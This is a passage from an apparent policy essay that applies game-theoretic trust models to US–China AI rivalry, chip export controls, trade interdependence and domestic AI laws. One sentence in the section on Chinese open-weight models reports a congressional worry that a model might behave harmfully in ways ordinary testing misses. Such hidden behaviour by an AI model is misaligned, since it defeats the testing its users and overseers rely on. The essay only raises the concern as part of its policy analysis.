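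Suppose Washington makes Beijing a promise that works only if three supplier governments cooperate, and each independently has a 0.9 probability of doing so. Even if Washington is sincere, the promise holds with a probability of only about 0.73. Like the risk that a rival will defect out of fear, this raises the trust Beijing needs, here from 0.5 to 0.69. The increase would be smaller if the suppliers usually acted together. If a Dutch government refused to cooperate, Chinese officials might also wrongly conclude that Washington had arranged the refusal.

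A concession to Beijing can also worry America's allies. Officials in Tokyo and Seoul may wonder what else Washington would trade away. According to Brookings' *Will China replace America on the world stage*, allies are already wondering whether Washington remains committed. This problem mostly affects the United States because, as Brooks and Wohlforth point out, almost all of the world's real alliances bind smaller states to it.

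In Kydd's model, the cost is a fixed amount, *c*, that a state loses by making a cooperative first move. If security-seeking and greedy states both pay it, the stakes that separate them become

2*t* − *c* ≤ α ≤ (2*t* − *c*) / (1 − 2*t*).

If greedy states can avoid the cost, the lower bound returns to 2*t* and the upper bound doesn't change. A cost of 0.1 is 5 percent of the 2 that a security-seeker gets from mutual cooperation in the second round.

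| Trust (*t*) | No cost | Both types lose 0.1 | Only security-seekers lose 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 0.67 to 2 | 0.57 to 1.70 | 0.67 to 1.70 |
| 1/4 | 0.50 to 1 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| 1/10 | 0.20 to 0.25 | 0.10 to 0.125 | None |

When upsetting allies hurts both types of state, the workable first steps get smaller but do not disappear until *c* reaches 2*t*, because upsetting allies is part of what makes the gesture believable. If a greedy state can avoid that harm, perhaps by telling its allies in private that the concession is a trick, then even a small harm to sincere states rules out reassurance when trust is low. But a state that planned to attack its rival might need its allies' bases more than a peaceful one would. In that case, a state's willingness to alarm its allies would be unusually good evidence that it did not plan to attack.

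Third parties also mattered in the US–Soviet rivalry. Both superpowers led alliances, and West German objections had helped to slow the thaw of 1963. In 1987 West Germany had 72 older Pershing missiles, built to carry American warheads, and Moscow wanted them gone as part of the INF deal. Chancellor Helmut Kohl agreed that August to scrap them, and Reagan and Gorbachev signed the treaty in December. Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, visited Moscow early that year and then wrote to Reagan that the West should encourage Gorbachev. So third parties do not make reassurance impossible. But they now make the technology itself, and the two sides are less clearly drawn. *Bipolarisation and Olympic-Style Competition in US-China Relations* (Pu, 2026) describes two powers pulling gradually away from the rest while remaining economically tied to each other, without the rigid blocs of the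 Cold War.

### How much of the hostility is ideological?

Lind attributes the worsening of US–China relations to the change in power. In Lind's account, once China became a superpower, its interests were bound to clash with America's, whatever its leaders believed. Tunsjø's emphasis on geography also suggests that the rivalry does not depend on ideology.

*Promethean Rivalry* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS, gives ideology a larger role. It treats AI competition as partly a contest between democracy and autocracy, and describes China as building and exporting tools for surveillance and censorship. It considers useful agreements with Beijing unlikely and recommends that the United States seek decisive technical superiority.

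Others doubt that the two countries are so far apart. Werbach (2025), in *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*, observes that the second Trump administration has moved closer to Chinese practice than most Western democracies by combining federal data and expanding the use of facial recognition in immigration enforcement. Kulacki (2025), in *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI*, reports that a Chinese expert said hopes of artificial general intelligence do not drive Party policy and most Chinese companies want products they can sell soon. One expert's remarks at a conference are weak evidence of the Party's intentions, but an American who believed them would see less of a struggle between systems.

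The disagreement matters because the cause of the hostility determines what could change a rival's mind. If power alone causes it, no reform inside China would reassure Washington much, but if ideology is part of the cause, a change in ideology is evidence about intentions.

The end of the Cold War is a partial test. Kenneth Waltz, the best-known theorist of bipolarity, insisted in 1989 that the Cold War would last as long as the structure that produced it. By then American opinion of the Soviet Union had changed. At his first press conference as president, in 1981, Reagan had said that Soviet leaders claimed the right to lie and cheat to achieve their goals. In Red Square in 1988, he said that his phrase "evil empire" belonged to another era. The Soviet Union was still a superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a purely structural account has difficulty explaining why opinion changed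 when it did. Its defenders can reply that the structure was weaker than it looked. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that the growing complexity of technology was already undermining Soviet power and that the usual indexes of power did not capture this.

But Soviet weakness alone would not have shown Americans what Soviet leaders wanted. Soviet doctrine had been a reason to expect expansion, so a retreat from it was a reason to expect less. Changes in a government's domestic policies are better evidence of such a retreat than changes in its slogans, because they are harder to fake.

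### A signal that is hard to exploit

*The Domestic Sources of International Trust*, by Penn State political scientist Roseanne McManus and her coauthors, presents a theory of how a state's domestic choices can build trust with a rival. Its main argument, according to Penn State's *McManus Publishes Article in APSR*, is that these choices often build trust better than arms cuts do, because they can reveal a state's intentions without leaving it open to exploitation.

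The theory depends on two conditions. What a government wants at home must be correlated with what it wants abroad, though a moderate correlation is enough. And what it gains from the domestic choice must be largely independent of what its rival does. For example, a government that reforms its land laws gets the benefits whatever its rival does, whereas one that cuts its missiles is in danger if its rival does not follow.

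The study adds independence to a game very like Kydd's, and the same can be done with the payoffs used so far. Let β be the share of a state's first-round payoff that depends only on its own choice. At β = 0 the game is Kydd's. At β = 1 a security-seeker gets its full reward for cooperating, 2α, even if the rival defects. A greedy state that imitates still gives up α, whatever the value of β, so the smallest informative step stays at 2*t*. The largest step that a security-seeker will risk becomes

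2*t* / (1 − 2*t* − 2β(1 − *t*)).

At a trust of 1/10, and assuming that both states have equally independent choices to make, the usable stakes widen quickly.

| Independence (β) | Usable first-round stakes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 to 0.25 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 to 0.45 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 to 2.50 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.20 upwards, with no limit |

Once β reaches one half, a security-seeker prefers to reform even if it is sure that its rival is greedy, so there is no upper limit at any level of trust. The Goldilocks problem goes away, and governments can begin with a big step, which is roughly what Gorbachev did.

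McManus and her coauthors disagree with Kydd about what happens when trust is very low. In their version without independence, nobody cooperates if trust is below a certain floor. Kydd's model has the same floor if both rounds have equal stakes, and with the payoffs used here, reassurance then needs a trust of at least 1/4. Kydd's solution is to make the first step smaller. McManus and her coauthors doubt that this works in practice, because rivals adjust their forces all the time, and the other side may not notice the loss of a few missiles or know how to interpret it. The disagreement is therefore more about whether governments can choose and recognise a step of the right size than about the mathematics, and for bitter rivals, McManus and her coauthors seem to have the stronger argument.

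The table assumes that the domestic choice reveals a state's type perfectly, which it never will. If a security-seeking government would carry out some reform with a probability of 0.8 and a greedy one with 0.4, seeing the reform raises a rival's trust from 0.10 to 0.18. That is far below the trust threshold, but it widens the range of usable arms concessions from 0.20–0.25 to 0.36–0.57. Domestic reform can therefore make international agreements easier to reach, but it does not replace them.

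A reform doesn't have to be liberal to have this effect. After Park Chung-hee seized power in South Korea in 1961, Washington worried about his past communist ties and withheld recognition. Park suppressed communists and began reforming the economy, and by the end of the year he was a guest at the White House. Before American officials gave him anything, he had shown them that he shared their preferences on the issue they cared about.

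### Gorbachev's reforms

The study's main case is the Soviet Union, where McManus and her coauthors think trust-building began with domestic reforms, before the INF treaty that Kydd emphasises. In 1986 Gorbachev let the dissident physicist Andrei Sakharov return from internal exile. George Shultz later wrote that this impressed some of Gorbachev's severest sceptics. The government also allowed more Soviet Jews to emigrate, relaxed censorship under *glasnost*, and legalised some private business under *perestroika*. American officials were debating whether the country was really changing as early as April 1986. Jack Matlock, Reagan's adviser on Soviet affairs, thought the Soviet foreign minister's new attitude to human rights had probably done the most to convince Shultz that their goals were compatible.

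Most of these policies fit the theory well. Gorbachev expected *glasnost* to reduce corruption and make the economy more efficient, and neither benefit depended much on Washington. But some of the policies were better evidence of peaceful intentions than others. A greedy Soviet leader would also have wanted a more productive economy, if only to pay for the army, so Americans should have learned little from *perestroika*. Allowing open criticism of the state was more informative, because it weakened the controls that a policy of confrontation relied on. Emigration was hardly a domestic matter. Congress had tied trade privileges to it since 1974, so Moscow was partly meeting an American demand when it let people leave.

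The timing is also less clear than the study suggests. It quotes the CIA's senior Soviet analyst of the period, who recalled that doubters could still expect a return to the old system until the political changes of September 1988, when the INF treaty was already nine months old. The study also presents Shultz's visit to Moscow in April 1987, when he and Gorbachev discussed economic reform at length, as building trust, but Gorbachev complained about that meeting to the Politburo at the time. The reforms probably did make American officials more willing to believe the concessions on missiles, but the record does not show that the reforms would have been enough to build trust without those concessions.

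### Do AI laws tell a rival anything?

McManus and her coauthors suggest that domestic reform might one day help the United States and China begin to build trust. If AI laws could serve as such reform, there are already plenty of them. Werbach notes that China has moved faster than the United States in regulating AI, with rules for public chatbots, a registry of algorithms and ethical guidelines. In the United States, individual states have taken the lead. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027.

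All of these laws are highly independent in the model's sense. California, for example, learns about dangerous incidents whether or not Beijing passes a similar law. But the laws don't correlate with foreign policy. Kulacki's Chinese colleague attributed Beijing's interest in regulation to worry about AI's social, cultural and political effects. A Chinese government would have that worry whether it planned to seize territory or to live peacefully with its neighbours. Suppose an American analyst thinks a security-seeking Chinese government would pass a given chatbot law with probability 0.9, and a greedy one with probability 0.8. If the analyst's trust was 0.10 before the law passed, it would rise to 0.11 afterwards.

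Americans who read China's AI regulations seem unmoved by them. The CNAS report acknowledges the regulations but still calls China's safety culture deficient and probably the greatest source of catastrophic risk. It focuses more on Chinese surveillance, which it treats as a sign of what Beijing wants for the rest of the world. So at least some Americans infer China's intentions abroad from its use of AI in domestic policing, but not from its safety rules.

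A further problem with the American laws is that California and New York do not conduct foreign policy, and the federal government has opposed state regulation. Werbach reports that Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and Kulacki describes the president as working to prevent regulation at every level. A Chinese official would therefore be wrong to read SB 53 as a sign of American restraint. Washington's opposition is more informative because it comes from the people who would negotiate with Beijing, but its motive is still ambiguous. The federal AI Action Plan includes language about winning a race, but a government with no hostile intentions toward China might also resist regulation to promote economic growth.

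Stricter laws would reveal more. If Beijing capped the computing power its armed forces could use for AI, and the analyst gave this a probability of 0.5 under a security-seeking government and 0.05 under a greedy one, trust would rise from 0.10 to 0.53, enough to cross the threshold. But such a law would leave China exposed if the United States did not follow. Although passed by a legislature, it would in effect be an arms concession, with β close to zero, and at a trust of 0.10 a security-seeking government would risk it only on a very small scale. Outsiders would also have to be able to check it. Belfield's proposals have the same limitation: domestic rules can assure a government that no company is secretly training a dangerous model on its territory, but other governments would need international monitoring to share that assurance.

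Other laws fall between these extremes. In the later stages of Belfield's scheme, regulators could forbid a company to begin a large training run or release a model. A government that gave regulators that power would be accepting some delay to its own industry, so passing the law would suggest that it cared about something besides winning. It would also lose some ground if its rival carried on at full speed. AI laws that would do a government little harm if its rival ignored them tend to be laws that a greedy government would pass anyway.

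Gorbachev's reforms largely avoided this trade-off because Americans already believed that Soviet repression and Soviet expansion had the same source. The closest Chinese equivalent would be a retreat from AI-assisted censorship, or from the facial recognition that, as Werbach notes, Beijing has used to enforce its policies towards Uyghurs in Xinjiang. Such a retreat would expose China to little military risk, and anyone who sees the rivalry as a contest between political systems would find it hard to explain away. It would mean much less to someone who agrees with Lind that the rivalry is caused by power. The United States would have trouble finding a comparable gesture because it already permits open criticism of its government.

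## Does economic interdependence help or hinder reassurance?

Washington and Beijing can make few reassuring gestures through domestic reform but far more through trade. In this respect, their rivalry is very different from the Cold War. Kornis, Guthrie and colleagues (1980), in *22d Quarterly Report to the Congress and the Trade Policy Committee*, recorded American trade with the Soviet Union in 1979, when American sales there were the highest of the decade. USAFacts' *What is the value of US trade* gives the figures for trade with China in 2025.

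| | US–Soviet trade, 1979 | US–China trade, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US exports | $3.6 billion | $93.3 billion (three largest categories of goods) |
| US imports | $0.87 billion | $274.6 billion (main categories of goods) |
| Main US export | Grain, soybeans and other farm products (78%) | Capital goods ($50.7 billion) |
| Main US import | Gold (more than half) | Consumer goods (43%) |

The Soviet Union took 2 percent of American exports in 1979 and supplied 0.4 percent of imports. At today's prices, that trade would come to about $20 billion. The goods in the right-hand column are worth about eighteen times as much, not counting services. The gap is wider in computing. American firms sold the Soviet Union $22.6 million of computers and parts in 1979, or perhaps $100 million in today's money. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, sold $2.4 billion of them to China in one quarter of 2026,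 according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

### What trade lets a government show

In *Investing in the Peace* (2001), Erik Gartzke, Quan Li and Charles Boehmer argued that economic ties help keep the peace mainly by conveying information. A government with such ties can go beyond talk without fighting, by canceling contracts, freezing investments or making threats that frighten its own investors. These steps hurt its own economy, so the rival learns how much it cares about the dispute without a war. They doubted the usual argument that trade prevents war because war would interrupt it. If both sides dread losing their trade, each can push the other harder, expecting it to back down. In their statistical tests, countries linked through capital markets had fewer military disputes, even after allowing for trade and democracy.

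President Carter used an option of this kind on January 4, 1980, when he suspended much of the grain trade and the sale of advanced technology in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The suspension conveyed American anger better than a speech could have, because the United States gave up sales to impose it. The Commerce Department cut its forecast of that year's exports to the Soviet Union from $4.8 billion to $1.5 billion.

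Carter's embargo conveyed resolve rather than reassurance. It showed Moscow how strongly Washington objected to the invasion of Afghanistan, but not whether Washington would take advantage of a Soviet concession, because lost export earnings hurt a state whether or not it intends to exploit concessions. Gartzke, Li and Boehmer's argument therefore supports only the part of the case for interdependence that concerns resolve.

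Firms can help with reassurance more directly, because they lose money when a leader breaks a promise to cooperate. *Costly Adjustments, Markets and International Reassurance* (2012) models two leaders who each say whether they intend to cooperate. Normally these statements would not be credible, because a leader would lose nothing by lying. But firms in fiercely competitive markets spend money preparing for cooperation before they know whether the promise is true, because a competitor that prepared first would take their business. If cooperation never comes, that money is wasted. A greedy leader who doesn't want firms to lose money for nothing will therefore not make the promise, so a security-seeking leader can be believed just by making it.

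In the payoffs used so far, a greedy leader gains 2 by exploiting a rival who believes the promise, so the leader will stay silent only if it loses more than 2 from the wasted spending. If it counts only a quarter of its firms' losses, those losses must exceed 8. The model also requires markets that work well or, failing that, firms that prefer cooperation to the status quo. Nvidia clearly prefers selling to China, but Chinese chipmakers have every reason to want those sales blocked.

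Governments can also adjust trade policy by almost any amount, which should help them find a suitable first step. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reports that earlier meetings between the two presidents produced a framework for $30 billion of tariff reductions and extended a trade truce to January 10, 2027. George Chen of the Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that starting with something easy, such as farm trade, could build mutual trust.

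Osgood would have agreed, but Kydd's model gives reasons for doubt. A greedy China would also buy American soybeans if that kept tariffs down. A government gives up very little by lifting a tariff it can restore next month, which makes the step safe but also uninformative. Similarly, the U.S. International Trade Commission judged in the 1970s that giving Soviet goods normal tariff treatment would increase trade more by pleasing Moscow than by lowering duties, since most Soviet exports already faced little or no duty. Yoder's work also implies that a state's behaviour over farm goods may reveal nothing about its goals in military technology. Trade in chips avoids this last problem because chips are the main physical input to AI.

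### Who could do without the trade?

Trade can raise or lower the trust threshold, depending on who would suffer if it stopped. Suppose that when a state exploits a cooperative rival, the victim retaliates and the exploiter loses *k* in trade. The victim also suffers an extra loss, *d*, because it relies on the exploiter for something it can't quickly replace. Otherwise, trade continues even if neither side cooperates on AI, as it does now.

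A security-seeking state with trust *t* that cooperates gets 2 from a cooperative rival and −(1 + *d*) from a greedy one. If it defects, it gets 1 − *k* from a cooperative rival and 0 from a greedy one. Cooperation pays when

*t* ≥ (1 + *d*) / (2 + *d* + *k*).

| Exploiter's lost trade (*k*) | Victim's extra loss (*d*) | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
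| 0 | 0.5 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.67 |

When a cheater and its victim would lose the same amount, the losses cancel, and the threshold is one half however much the two countries trade. A large volume of trade therefore makes cooperation easier only if the cheater would lose more than the victim. If the victim would lose more, trade makes cooperation harder.

Once *k* exceeds 1, a greedy state gets less than 1 by exploiting a cooperative rival. Mutual cooperation gives it 1, so it cooperates too. This is a benefit of trade, but it isn't trust, because the state's goals haven't changed and its rival can't tell from its cooperation what it would do if the trade ended.

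Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman explained in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019) why *d* can be so large. Global networks of payments, data and components tend to run through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can watch what its rivals do there (the "panopticon effect") or shut them out (the "chokepoint effect"). The hubs grow because they are efficient, so the same process that increases trade gives some states more power to coerce others. The chip industry is a nearly perfect example because it depends on a handful of indispensable suppliers in Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Washington has authority over much of the industry because American law applies to many foreign products made with American technology.

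China also has a hub, since it refines most of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets for electric cars, missiles and other products, and dominates the supply of several other minor metals. In July 2023, according to The Strategist's *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), Beijing responded to the first American chip controls by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need.

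Dale Copeland argues in *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015) that a dependent state will be peaceful if it expects trade to continue, but may fight if it expects its rival to cut it off. The best-known case is Japan's attack on the United States in 1941, months after Washington stopped selling it oil. Copeland has also argued that hopes of future trade with the West encouraged Soviet moderation in the early 1970s and again under Gorbachev. If so, the tiny figures for 1979 are a weaker guide than they seem to how much trade mattered in the Cold War.

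The value of *k* in the model depends on whether a state expects trade to continue, because losing trade it expects to lose anyway can't deter it. Suppose the trade is worth 1.5. If a greedy state sees a 60 percent chance that the trade would otherwise continue, the expected loss is 0.9, which is below 1 and too small to deter it. At 80 percent, the expected loss is 1.2, which is enough. Copeland goes further and argues that even a security-seeking state may strike first if it fears economic decline.

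### Four years of chip controls

The chip trade is the best available test of these arguments, because each government has both opened and closed it. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, announced controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment bound for China. Wilson Sonsini's *BIS Implements New Semiconductor- and Supercomputer-related Export Controls and End-Use Controls* (2022) notes that the bureau also expanded its authority over certain foreign-made products. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) added to the controls. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and in April 2025 Washington stopped those sales too.

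These measures exploited a chokepoint in the way Farrell and Newman describe. They also made it harder to ask Beijing for help on other issues. The Strategist asked in 2023 how Washington could persuade Beijing to join a system for controlling dangerous AI while running another system aimed at China. In 2025, the Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argued that the controls would rule out any agreed international regime for AI safety. That was too strong, since the two presidents agreed in 2026 to improve communication about AI risks, though their agreement falls far short of a regime.

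Washington relaxed the controls three times in the following months.

| American step | Purpose that officials gave | Beijing's response |
|---|---|---|
| H20 sales resume, summer 2025 | Keep Chinese developers using American technology | Discouraged purchases |
| Rule on listed companies' affiliates suspended, November 2025 | Carry out a truce | Suspended its newest rare-earth controls |
| H200 sales allowed, January 2026 | Preserve American leadership in AI | Restricted imports |

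Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC in July 2025 that the aim of selling Nvidia's H20 chip to China was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology, while withholding the best chips. Washington also arranged to take 15 percent of the sales revenue. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to answer questions about security flaws in the H20 and urged companies not to buy it. The Financial Times reported that Lutnick's remarks had insulted Chinese leaders and hardened their position.

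Even without the remarks, Beijing would have had little reason to feel reassured. A Chinese official whose trust in the United States is 0.30 might think that a security-seeking American government would sell such chips with probability 0.5, and a greedy one, hoping to create dependence, with probability 0.6. Seeing the sale would then lower the official's trust slightly, to 0.26.

The H200 is a much more powerful chip, and there is a stronger case for seeing its sale as a real concession. Companies use it to train advanced models as well as to run them. An American government set on denying China any chance of catching up would surely have blocked the sale, as many in Congress wanted. But Washington did not present the sale as a gesture of restraint. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption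 of denial with case-by-case review, which the bureau justified by the need to preserve American technological superiority. The bureau kept performance limits. Baker McKenzie explains that exporters also had to certify that American buyers had enough supply, submit chips to testing in the United States and guard against misuse by remote users. The chips were also subject to a 25 percent tariff when they passed through the United States on their way from Taiwan.

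Osgood wanted such steps announced as moves to lower tension. Washington announced this one as a way to stay ahead, and charged for it.

Beijing was slow to admit Nvidia's H200 chips. In July, after Washington had licensed more buyers, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) still described deliveries as negligible. The first chips for ByteDance and Tencent arrived in August, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Washington had apparently licensed each company to buy up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. AsiaOne reports that by November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, while about 600,000 more were in Hong Kong because Beijing would not let them in. Nvidia then said that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, without explaining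 why or for how long.

Chinese companies were short of computing power, so refusing the chips hurt them. Copeland's theory explains the refusal well. Washington had banned the H20 and then allowed it within a few months, so a Chinese planner could reasonably expect similar reversals on the H200. In the model, Beijing accepted a loss now to reduce *d* later. Beijing also had a good commercial reason to refuse, because doing so protected a market for Chinese chipmakers. But an American official couldn't learn much about China's goals from the refusal, because a government would want its own chips whether it was peaceful and feared a cut-off or was preparing for a war in which a cut-off was certain.

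The chips in Hong Kong also fit poorly with the market theory of reassurance. Firms had made a costly adjustment because they expected trade, and it turned out to be largely futile, at least for now, but this did not stop Beijing. Part of the explanation may be that much of the loss fell on an American company, and the theory works only if leaders care about the firms their promises mislead.

### The exchange that worked

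Only the suspension of the affiliates rule drew a clear concession in return. Under that rule, the United States extended its blacklist in September 2025 to subsidiaries at least half owned by listed companies, which covered many more Chinese firms. Ten days later, China announced its broadest rare-earth controls yet, covering even some foreign-made products that contained Chinese material. It had already restricted some rare earths that spring, and the Cairo Review warned of stoppages at electric-car factories. After Trump and Xi met at the end of October, each side suspended its new measure for a year. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) set the US suspension to end on November 9, 2026 unless it issued an extension.

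Trust isn't needed to explain this exchange, though it looks like the reciprocity Osgood hoped for. Each government had shown that it could hurt the other, and each got relief in return for offering it. This roughly matches the third row of the threshold table, where both sides depend on each other and the losses cancel. Each side kept its chokepoint and promised only not to use it for twelve months. A greedy state would have accepted the bargain as readily as a security-seeking one, since it could keep its chokepoint and escape the damage.

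Still, unlike the chip sales, the exchange gave each government a reason to expect the other to keep its word for a while, because each could retaliate in kind if the other broke it. Copeland considers such stable expectations valuable even between states that distrust each other. The truce lasted well into 2026, and the two sides extended it.

### Smuggling and the November 2026 rule

To keep its chip controls effective, the United States has to close loopholes in them, but doing so can look to China like a new attack. Some Chinese companies got around the controls by obtaining banned chips through other countries, and others rented computing power in foreign data centres, which was often legal. The best-known suspect is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that served Chinese customers from data centres in Southeast Asia. American investigators think it may have diverted advanced Nvidia chips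 to China.

The Bureau of Industry and Security responded with a series of fixes. On May 31 it confirmed that the licence requirement covers Chinese companies' subsidiaries wherever they are (Crowell & Moring, *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities*, 2026). On November 16 it issued a rule on access from abroad. Exporters now also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass them on (Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). Overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies must identify their users (ABC News, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*, 2026). The rule uses both of Farrell and Newman's effects, because the licence requirement lets Washington deny access to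 American chips and the reporting duty lets it see who is using them.

The bureau described this as closing a way around existing restrictions. Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quotes a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson as saying the rule ran counter to understandings between the two sides. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures.

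How much the rule damages trust depends on which description a Chinese official believes. Trust again starts at 0.30. If the official thinks a security-seeking American government would have issued the rule with probability 0.8, and a greedy one with probability 0.9, trust falls to 0.28. If the official instead thinks a security-seeking government would have honoured the truce, and gives it only a 0.3 probability of issuing the rule, trust falls to about 0.13. The two governments had evidently not agreed on what the truce allowed, so an act that Washington may have thought routine could seriously damage trust.

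Asked that day why the Commerce Department had been slow to act against Megaspeed, Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held off to avoid a "blow up" with China. If that is true, Washington had been practising restraint for some time, but an unannounced concession could hardly reassure Beijing, which heard of it only after Washington had withdrawn it.

The rule took effect at once, without the usual notice and comment, while the truce was still in force and three days before the two presidents met in Shenzhen. A Chinese company deciding whether to build its business on American chips will remember that. So the controls have probably weakened one way trade can promote peace, which is by giving each side something to lose later. As China makes more of its own chips, it will fear an American cut-off less, and the danger Copeland describes should shrink, but the prospect of buying American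 chips will also do less to restrain it.

### Chinese models in American companies

American companies also depend on Chinese AI. Chinese developers release many of their best systems as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. American companies have adopted them because they are cheap, easy to adapt and close to the leading American models in performance. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on China published a joint report calling this adoption a security risk (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). They had examined Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

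The chairmen compare the models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei. Another House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to remove, since a company can adapt and rename one and build it into other products without saying where it came from.

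They also see a plan behind the low prices. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and researchers at a state academy wrote of combining cheap exports with ties that customers would find hard to break. State funds help developers absorb heavy losses. The chairmen attribute much of the models' quality to distillation, meaning training on the outputs of stronger American models. The House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026) appeared under a headline accusing China of trying to get American companies "addicted" to Chinese AI, the same word Lutnick used for the effect the H20 was meant to have on Chinese developers.

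The chairmen make a reasonable case that American companies could become dependent, but the dependence would give Beijing less power than Washington has over chips. If Beijing banned exports of new models, DoorDash could keep running the one it had already downloaded. It would miss later improvements, but it could switch to a more expensive American model after some months of work. A Chinese company that loses access to Nvidia's chips can also keep using the ones it has, but it has fewer other suppliers. In the formal model, *d* is therefore smaller for the American companies. A company that runs a Chinese model on its own servers also needn't send its data to China. The chairmen also raise a more serious worry, that a model might behave in harmful ways that ordinary testing doesn't reveal. That risk would exist even if American companies could easily replace Chinese models.

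The report is weaker as evidence of hostile intentions, because a security-seeking Chinese government would also want its companies to win foreign customers and might subsidise them. American companies chose the models for their price and performance. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) gave the opposite explanation, that Congress feared losing America's technological dominance. Each side treats its own exports as ordinary business and the other's as a trap. In October Washington ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI, and China's commerce ministry replied that the companies' services were safe and reliable, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). That assurance was unlikely to persuade Americans who remembered Huawei.

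An export could reassure a customer if the seller gave up the means of using it as leverage. Some Chinese developers have released models under permanent licences that let anyone use and change them for free. The developer gives up possible fees, but a government that planned to use the model as leverage would give up much more, so the release is some evidence that it has no such plan. The House chairmen found that the terms are becoming more restrictive, with new licences requiring some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. They also cite reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Washington would have trouble making a comparable promise about chips. It could license sales for ten years, but the November rule showed how quickly it can change the terms.

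## What does restraint signal when AI is both civilian and military?

When Gorbachev gave up the Soviet Union's intermediate-range missiles in 1987, the country lost military capability but nothing that its hospitals, factories or universities used. That loss would have mattered mainly to a leader with aggressive plans, so the concession was evidence about Gorbachev's intentions.

A limit on AI would hold back a country's economy as well as its military. If China stopped training larger models, its drug companies and software firms would fall behind along with its army. A security-seeking government would regret that economic loss as much as a greedy one, so either might refuse the limit for economic reasons unrelated to how it would treat a trusting rival.

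Let *g* be the civilian benefit that a state gives up by limiting AI, measured on the same scale as the payoffs used so far, and suppose the state loses it whatever its rival does. A security-seeking state with trust *t* that cooperates now gets 2*t* − (1 − *t*) − *g* on average. It still gets *t* if it defects. Cooperation pays when

*t* ≥ (1 + *g*) / 2.

| Civilian benefit lost (*g*) | Trust threshold |
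|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.63 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1.00 |
| More than 1 | No level of trust is enough |

Once *g* exceeds 1, a security-seeking state does better by pressing on even if it is certain its rival will hold back. As long as *g* is below 2, the state still prefers mutual restraint to mutual competition, so the game has become a prisoners' dilemma without any change in either state's goals. Dasdan's assumption that AI competition is a prisoners' dilemma could therefore be right even if neither government is greedy.

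A high *g* also makes refusals hard to interpret. Suppose an American official's trust in China is 0.30. The official thinks a security-seeking China would accept a cut in missiles with probability 0.8, and a greedy one with probability 0.2. For a general limit on AI, the official puts the probabilities at 0.10 and 0.05, because neither type would want to give up the growth.

| | Missile cut | General limit on AI |
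|---|---|---|
| Trust if China accepts | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Trust if China refuses | 0.10 | 0.29 |

Refusing the missile cut would be strong evidence that the other state can't be trusted, but refusing the AI limit should barely lower the official's trust. Accepting the AI limit would still be good evidence that the state can be trusted, but the official should expect it to accept only about one time in fifteen.

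Nobody knows how large *g* is. It would be smaller for a limit that left existing models in use. It could be negative for a government that feared losing control of its own AI, since that government would gain by holding back regardless of what its rival did. Restraint would then be easier to agree on but no more informative, because a greedy government would also fear losing control.

### Telling military technology from civilian

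The obvious way to reduce *g* is to limit only military AI, but this requires each side to be able to tell the other's military AI from its civilian AI. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) studies this problem across the whole history of modern weapons. It starts from the premise that almost every technology has both military and civilian uses, including all those that states have managed to control, so dual use alone can't explain why some arms talks fail.

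Vaynman and Volpe think two properties of a technology matter. Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. This depends on what the technology looks like, how engineers develop it, where governments deploy it, and how fast a civilian version can become a weapon. When distinguishability is low, each side needs more monitoring to catch cheating. Integration is how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the civilian economy. Monitoring does more damage when integration is high, because an inspector checking one thing also sees many others. A technology that is both hard to distinguish and widely used is in what they call the dead zone, where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much.

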